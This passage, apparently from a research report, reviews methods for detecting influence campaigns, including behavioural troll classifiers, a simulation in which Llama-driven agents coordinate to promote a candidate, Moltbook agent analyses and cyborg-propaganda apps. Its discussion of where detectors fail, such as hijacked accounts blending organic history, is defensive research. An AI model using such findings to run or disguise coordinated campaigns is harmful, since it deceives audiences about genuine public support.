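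But campaigns found this way also tend to come from careless operators. A cautious operator can run a model privately, while these operators used an American company's service and often revealed who they were or what they were doing. The program in Bangladesh was called "fake_news_3.py", and the Iranian operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Repetitive requests are probably also easier to notice than varied ones. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above a 1 or 2, whereas more than half of those in the table do.

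The known cases show that many operators keep repeating themselves after they adopt AI, but not how many others have stopped. AI companies and platforms could reduce this uncertainty by comparing their records. For each campaign that an AI company found through prompts alone, they could publish the share of the campaign's accounts that the platform had already flagged. This would estimate the platform's recall on campaigns that nobody had found by looking for repetition, although it would leave out operators who run their own models.

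## Adding evidence from how accounts behave

Some researchers think detectors should rely less on what accounts post and more on how they behave. A language model can reword a post in seconds, they argue, but someone still has to decide when to post, whom to answer and when to start a discussion. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, tested this idea by comparing a behavioural detector with a text-based one on the same accounts.

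### Turning an account's history into a policy

Schneider and colleagues treat a Reddit account's history as a series of situations and actions. A situation is the latest event, such as the account starting a thread or receiving a reply. An action is what the account did next. There are 12 situations and six actions: starting a thread, commenting on a thread's opening post, waiting for a reply, and replying to a comment with agreement, disagreement or neither.

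An account's policy is the chance that it takes each action in each situation. The simplest way to estimate it is to count:

π(a | s) = (times the account took action *a* in situation *s*) ÷ (times the account was in situation *s*)

The table shows an invented example in which two accounts each received 20 replies. It treats the three kinds of reply as one action.

| Next action | Ordinary user | Troll |
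|---|---|---|
| Reply to a comment | 12 (0.60) | 1 (0.05) |
| Wait for a reply | 5 (0.25) | 3 (0.15) |
| Comment on an opening post | 2 (0.10) | 2 (0.10) |
| Start a new thread | 1 (0.05) | 14 (0.70) |

Trolls usually start a new conversation where an ordinary user would continue the current one. A full policy has 12 × 6 = 72 of these numbers, and a classifier learns which combinations are typical of trolls. The team also tried two more elaborate ways of estimating policies. One trains a simulated user until another program can't reliably tell its actions from the real account's, and the other infers what rewards would explain the account's choices.

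A policy uses very little of the text, but it does include whether a reply agreed or disagreed, which the team determined with a language classifier.

### Behaviour compared with text

In 2018 Reddit named 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency. Schneider and colleagues could retrieve activity for only 147 of them, and kept the 99 with at least ten interactions. They added 11,965 organic accounts, for a total of 12,064 accounts and more than 38 million steps of activity. In each test, they paired every suspected troll with an organic account whose history was about as long.

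The best behavioural classifier had a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used text embeddings. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for organic accounts. In a sample of 198 accounts, these scores correspond to roughly 10 mistakes by the behavioural classifier and 17 by the text classifier.

The gap was much wider when the classifiers used only an account's first three actions, with scores of 91.4% for behaviour and 74.2% for text. At first, trolls often started several threads in a row, while organic users more often began by replying to someone. Fifty of the 99 trolls mainly started threads, and another 31 mainly commented on opening posts. But some organic users may have joined Reddit years before the data begins in 2015, so their first recorded actions may not show how new users behave.

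After ten actions, the best behavioural classifier caught 89% of the trolls and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the organic accounts. The text classifier caught 82% and wrongly flagged 17%. If one account in a hundred on a platform were a troll, only about 10% of the accounts flagged by the behavioural classifier would be trolls, compared with about 5% of those flagged by the text classifier.

The policies may not be essential. A simpler method that counted actions and the pauses between them scored 89.8% after ten actions, about the same as the three kinds of policy.

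To test the method on bad data, the team replaced some of each account's actions with random ones. The score of the simplest policy fell from 94.4% to 93.4% when they replaced 10% of the actions, and to 90.9% when they replaced 40%. The method can therefore tolerate incomplete or scrambled records. But an operator trying to pass as an ordinary user would not act at random, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle deliberate imitation.

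The team came closer to that in another test, which simulated hijacked accounts whose histories began with an organic user's behaviour and posts and then switched to a troll's. When the organic part made up 10% of the history, detection from behaviour scored 90.1% and detection from text 88.1%. When it made up half, behaviour lost its advantage, scoring 86.1% against 86.6% for text.

Three real trolls also consistently passed as organic. They mostly replied to other people, and their posts contained no clear signs of propaganda either. Reddit may have identified them from information that outsiders can't see, such as IP addresses, or may have been wrong about them.

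### An earlier study in which text did better

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (*Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, 2023) had tried a similar idea on 342 Russian trolls and 1,981 other Twitter accounts from the 2016 US election. They recorded what each account did and how others responded to it, then trained a neural network to label 200-step stretches of this record as troll-like or not. An account's "Troll Score" is the share of its stretches that the network labels troll-like. This score separated trolls from other users with an AUC of about 0.91.

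The network's AUC on single stretches was about 0.99 using both an account's actions and other people's responses, but only about 0.82 using actions alone. This fits the idea that trolls carry on with their assignment whether or not anyone responds. The need for responses also makes the method hard to use on old data, because Twitter's archive of removed accounts doesn't include other users' replies to them.

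On the same accounts, two older text-based methods had AUCs above 0.99. On 145 accounts from other campaigns, active during the 2020 election, the behaviour-based method had an AUC of about 0.80 and the text-based methods 0.97 to 0.98. Ezzeddine and colleagues suggest that the text-based methods did so well on the Russian trolls because they picked up mistakes typical of non-native English. A language model would correct most of those mistakes, so the text-based methods might lose much of their advantage on an AI-written campaign, but the study didn't test this.

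The two studies probably got different results for text because they used different text classifiers. Schneider and colleagues took embeddings from a general-purpose model without training it further. The methods in the earlier comparison used features chosen to catch Russian trolls, and one also used profile information. A stronger text classifier might have closed the gap on Reddit.

Neither study is a good reason to stop looking at content. Schneider and colleagues call behaviour a complement to text. They recommend combining the two and sending uncertain cases to an analyst.

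### When software runs the accounts

Both studies tested their main method on human trolls. They show that a detector can find troll-farm staff without reading their posts, but not that it could find a campaign in which software decides what each account does. The Russian trolls' habits may well have come from their jobs, since a writer with a quota of posts has little reason to stay in a long conversation. Accounts run by software need not share those habits, so the argument that behaviour is harder to fake than text is weaker when software runs the accounts.

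Behaviour can adapt too, as Tian and Rizoiu showed with simulated agents that chose the type and timing of their posts. A detector trained on these agents missed 65% fewer of them than one trained only on archived campaigns, with a similar rate of false alarms. Behaviour was still useful for detection, but the detector had to be trained on examples of the new behaviour.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a campaign run entirely by AI agents. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 organic agents, half of whom were sympathetic. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote for all 50. In one setting, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they also discussed their results every five rounds and agreed on a strategy.

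| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Average similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Even campaign agents that didn't know who their teammates were mostly re-shared each other's posts, presumably because they were looking for posts that supported the same candidate. If campaign agents had picked accounts to re-share at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to teammates. The posts that campaign agents wrote were also much more alike than the organic agents' posts. In this simulation, the automated campaign left plenty of evidence in both its content and its behaviour.

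But the researchers neither ran a detector nor asked the agents to avoid one. They describe the coordination as emerging without explicit guidelines, yet according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions for coordination. A random number generator also partly determined which type of action each agent took. The results therefore show whom the agents amplified, but not whether AI agents have recognisable policies of the kind Schneider and colleagues measured.

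Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides some evidence from accounts run by software. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents there that might share an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of four signs: posting identical text, being active at the same times, having numbered versions of the same name, or replying to themselves. There were more than 20,000 instances of copied text, but only 160 pairs of agents had closely matching activity. Nobody knows how many of these agents had the same operator, so the figures don't show how accurate the signs are.

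*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used posting rhythms to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people were steering. After a reset forced some agents to wait for a human to log them back in, the two groups returned on different timelines, which suggests that the rhythms reflected a real difference. Content clues such as promotional keywords had no significant association with the rhythms. Timing can therefore help show whether a person is steering an account, which these simple content clues miss. It can't identify propaganda by itself, because honest users steer their agents too.

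### Sudden changes in behaviour

An operator may buy an old account, leave it dormant or switch it to a new subject. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, look for the resulting changes. They write an account's history as a string of symbols for posts, reposts, replies and pauses. A second string records whether each post contains elements such as text, links, hashtags or images, but not its wording. They split both strings into sessions at long pauses, such as an hour, and measure how much each session differs from the one before.

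The version that worked best on state-linked campaigns measures the difference with file compression:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the size of a string after compression, *x* and *y* are two sessions, and *xy* is one followed by the other. Suppose the sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes. If they follow the same pattern, the two together might take 55 bytes, which gives a distance of 0.3. If they have little in common, they might take 85 bytes, which gives 0.9. A classifier then compares the spread of an account's distances with the spread for labelled accounts.

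Organic users usually changed a moderate amount. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, but the patterns differed between campaigns.

Across 32 campaigns from Twitter's archive, the method's F1 averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. A method that links accounts by when they are active averaged 0.76. But the new method had an advantage because it could learn from every other labelled account in the same campaign. It would probably be more useful for finding the remaining members of a known campaign than for discovering a new one.

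Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested the method on fox8, a botnet run with ChatGPT, where it scored 0.94. Two older methods, which link accounts by shared retweets or matching activity times, both scored 0.99 even though AI wrote the posts. The bots changed their mix of actions about as much as humans did, but differed more from humans in how often they switched between kinds of content.

That is encouraging, but fox8's bots amplified each other heavily. Matching by timing can also fail when a campaign spreads out its posts, as it did on *TeleTwin*'s slower campaigns.

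### Real people who post AI-written messages

Cyborg propaganda is harder to detect from behaviour because real people post the messages on their own accounts. The accounts have genuine histories, and their owners post at normal hours and argue with their friends. A classifier that examines one account at a time would correctly label each one organic.

Tools for this kind of campaign are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also point to an older app, Act.IL, which organised volunteers to amplify pro-Israel messages until 2022.

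Whether this is manipulation depends on what the audience has a right to know. Critics say that readers think they are seeing many people reach the same view independently, when one organiser chose the message and when to post it. Even if everyone who posts sincerely agrees with the message, readers get a false impression of how much spontaneous support it has.

Defenders of coordinated posting compare it to a trade union. Residents who oppose a company's plans may have no chance of being heard individually against paid advertising, so they pool their influence. A model can also help people express opinions they struggle to put into words. In an authoritarian state, posting at the same time could protect dissidents, since the authorities can't easily punish thousands of people at once. Campaigns have long given supporters scripts for phone calls and letters, and few people would call that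 fraud.

Kunst and colleagues accept that the defence could work in principle, but only if four conditions hold:

- Poorly funded groups can use the tools on similar terms to rich ones.
- Participants can see who wrote and paid for the instruction.
- Participants can substantially change the text.
- The organiser is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

They argue that the commercial platforms fail all four. This is plausible for the second and fourth, since hiding the organiser makes the posts look spontaneous. It's less certain for the third, because nobody seems to have measured how often users edit the suggested text. But the conditions concern how a campaign treats its supporters and the public, and a detector can't determine that from their posts.

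A detector could still find that the posts are coordinated. Kunst and colleagues suggest looking for unusually synchronised posting and for themes that spread differently from those in ordinary conversation. They also recommend investigating the organiser's app, for example by tracing its domains or signing up as a volunteer to see what instructions it sends. An app that recruits thousands of people has to be reasonably easy to find, unlike a covert botnet.

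For this reason, they want to regulate the organisers rather than the people who post. They propose that a platform register as a political committee if it writes or selects the content, directs when users post it and whom they target, and takes money from a political actor for doing so. To apply this test, an analyst would need contracts and payment records, which text matching cannot supply.

### Combining content, behaviour and infrastructure

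Analysts who attribute campaigns already combine several types of evidence. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) sorts this evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual, and separates open sources from proprietary ones such as a platform's own records. The categories come from a 2022 report by James Pamment and Victoria Smith. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) tests a framework with the same three types of evidence on real cases. It also covers how confident an analyst can be, and the legal and ethical questions attribution raises.

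An analyst might start with content, because posts that make the same claim give a manageable list of accounts to check. The analyst could then check whether those accounts also act more alike than organic accounts that discuss the same subject. Infrastructure, such as shared hosting or domain registrations, and the account records that AI companies hold can then help show who runs the accounts.

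Each signal needs its own baseline. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) explains this for the apps that accounts use to post. Two accounts can look similar just because both use a popular app. The method therefore shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled accounts are at least as similar as the real ones. If this happens in 3 shuffles out of 1,000, the similarity is probably not a coincidence, but if it happens in 400, the similarity is very weak evidence that the accounts are linked.

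Combining signals can help. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tested a model that combined four kinds of signal and took timing into account. It ranked first on one measure of precision and second overall. Models that used only one of the signals also ranked in the top half.

How much a second signal adds depends on whether it misclassifies the same accounts as the first. Suppose a platform has 100 campaign accounts and 9,900 organic ones. A content signal flags 80% of the campaign accounts and 4% of the organic ones, while a behavioural signal flags 80% of the campaign accounts and 8% of the organic ones. The analyst investigates only accounts that both signals flag.

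| Evidence | Campaign accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 64 | 32 | 67% |
| Both signals, mostly shared errors | 64 | 297 | 18% |

In the second row, an organic account that sets off the content signal is no more likely than any other organic account to set off the behavioural one, so only 8% of the 396 false alarms remain. In the third row, 75% remain, because whatever made those accounts look similar in content usually made them look similar in behaviour too. In that case, requiring both signals loses the analyst 16 campaign accounts and barely improves precision.

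Detectors that average many signals have the same problem. By the correction used earlier for repeated posts, four signals whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as about 1.6 independent ones.

Content and timing often produce the same false positives, because news can prompt unconnected people to post similar things at the same time. If the council publishes figures showing that fewer people visit the shops near the tram, dozens of residents may make the same complaint within the hour. Their posts will match in meaning, link and timing, but the council's figures are an innocent explanation for all three matches. The figures would not explain why the same accounts also promote several supposedly unrelated local news sites that share a private server.
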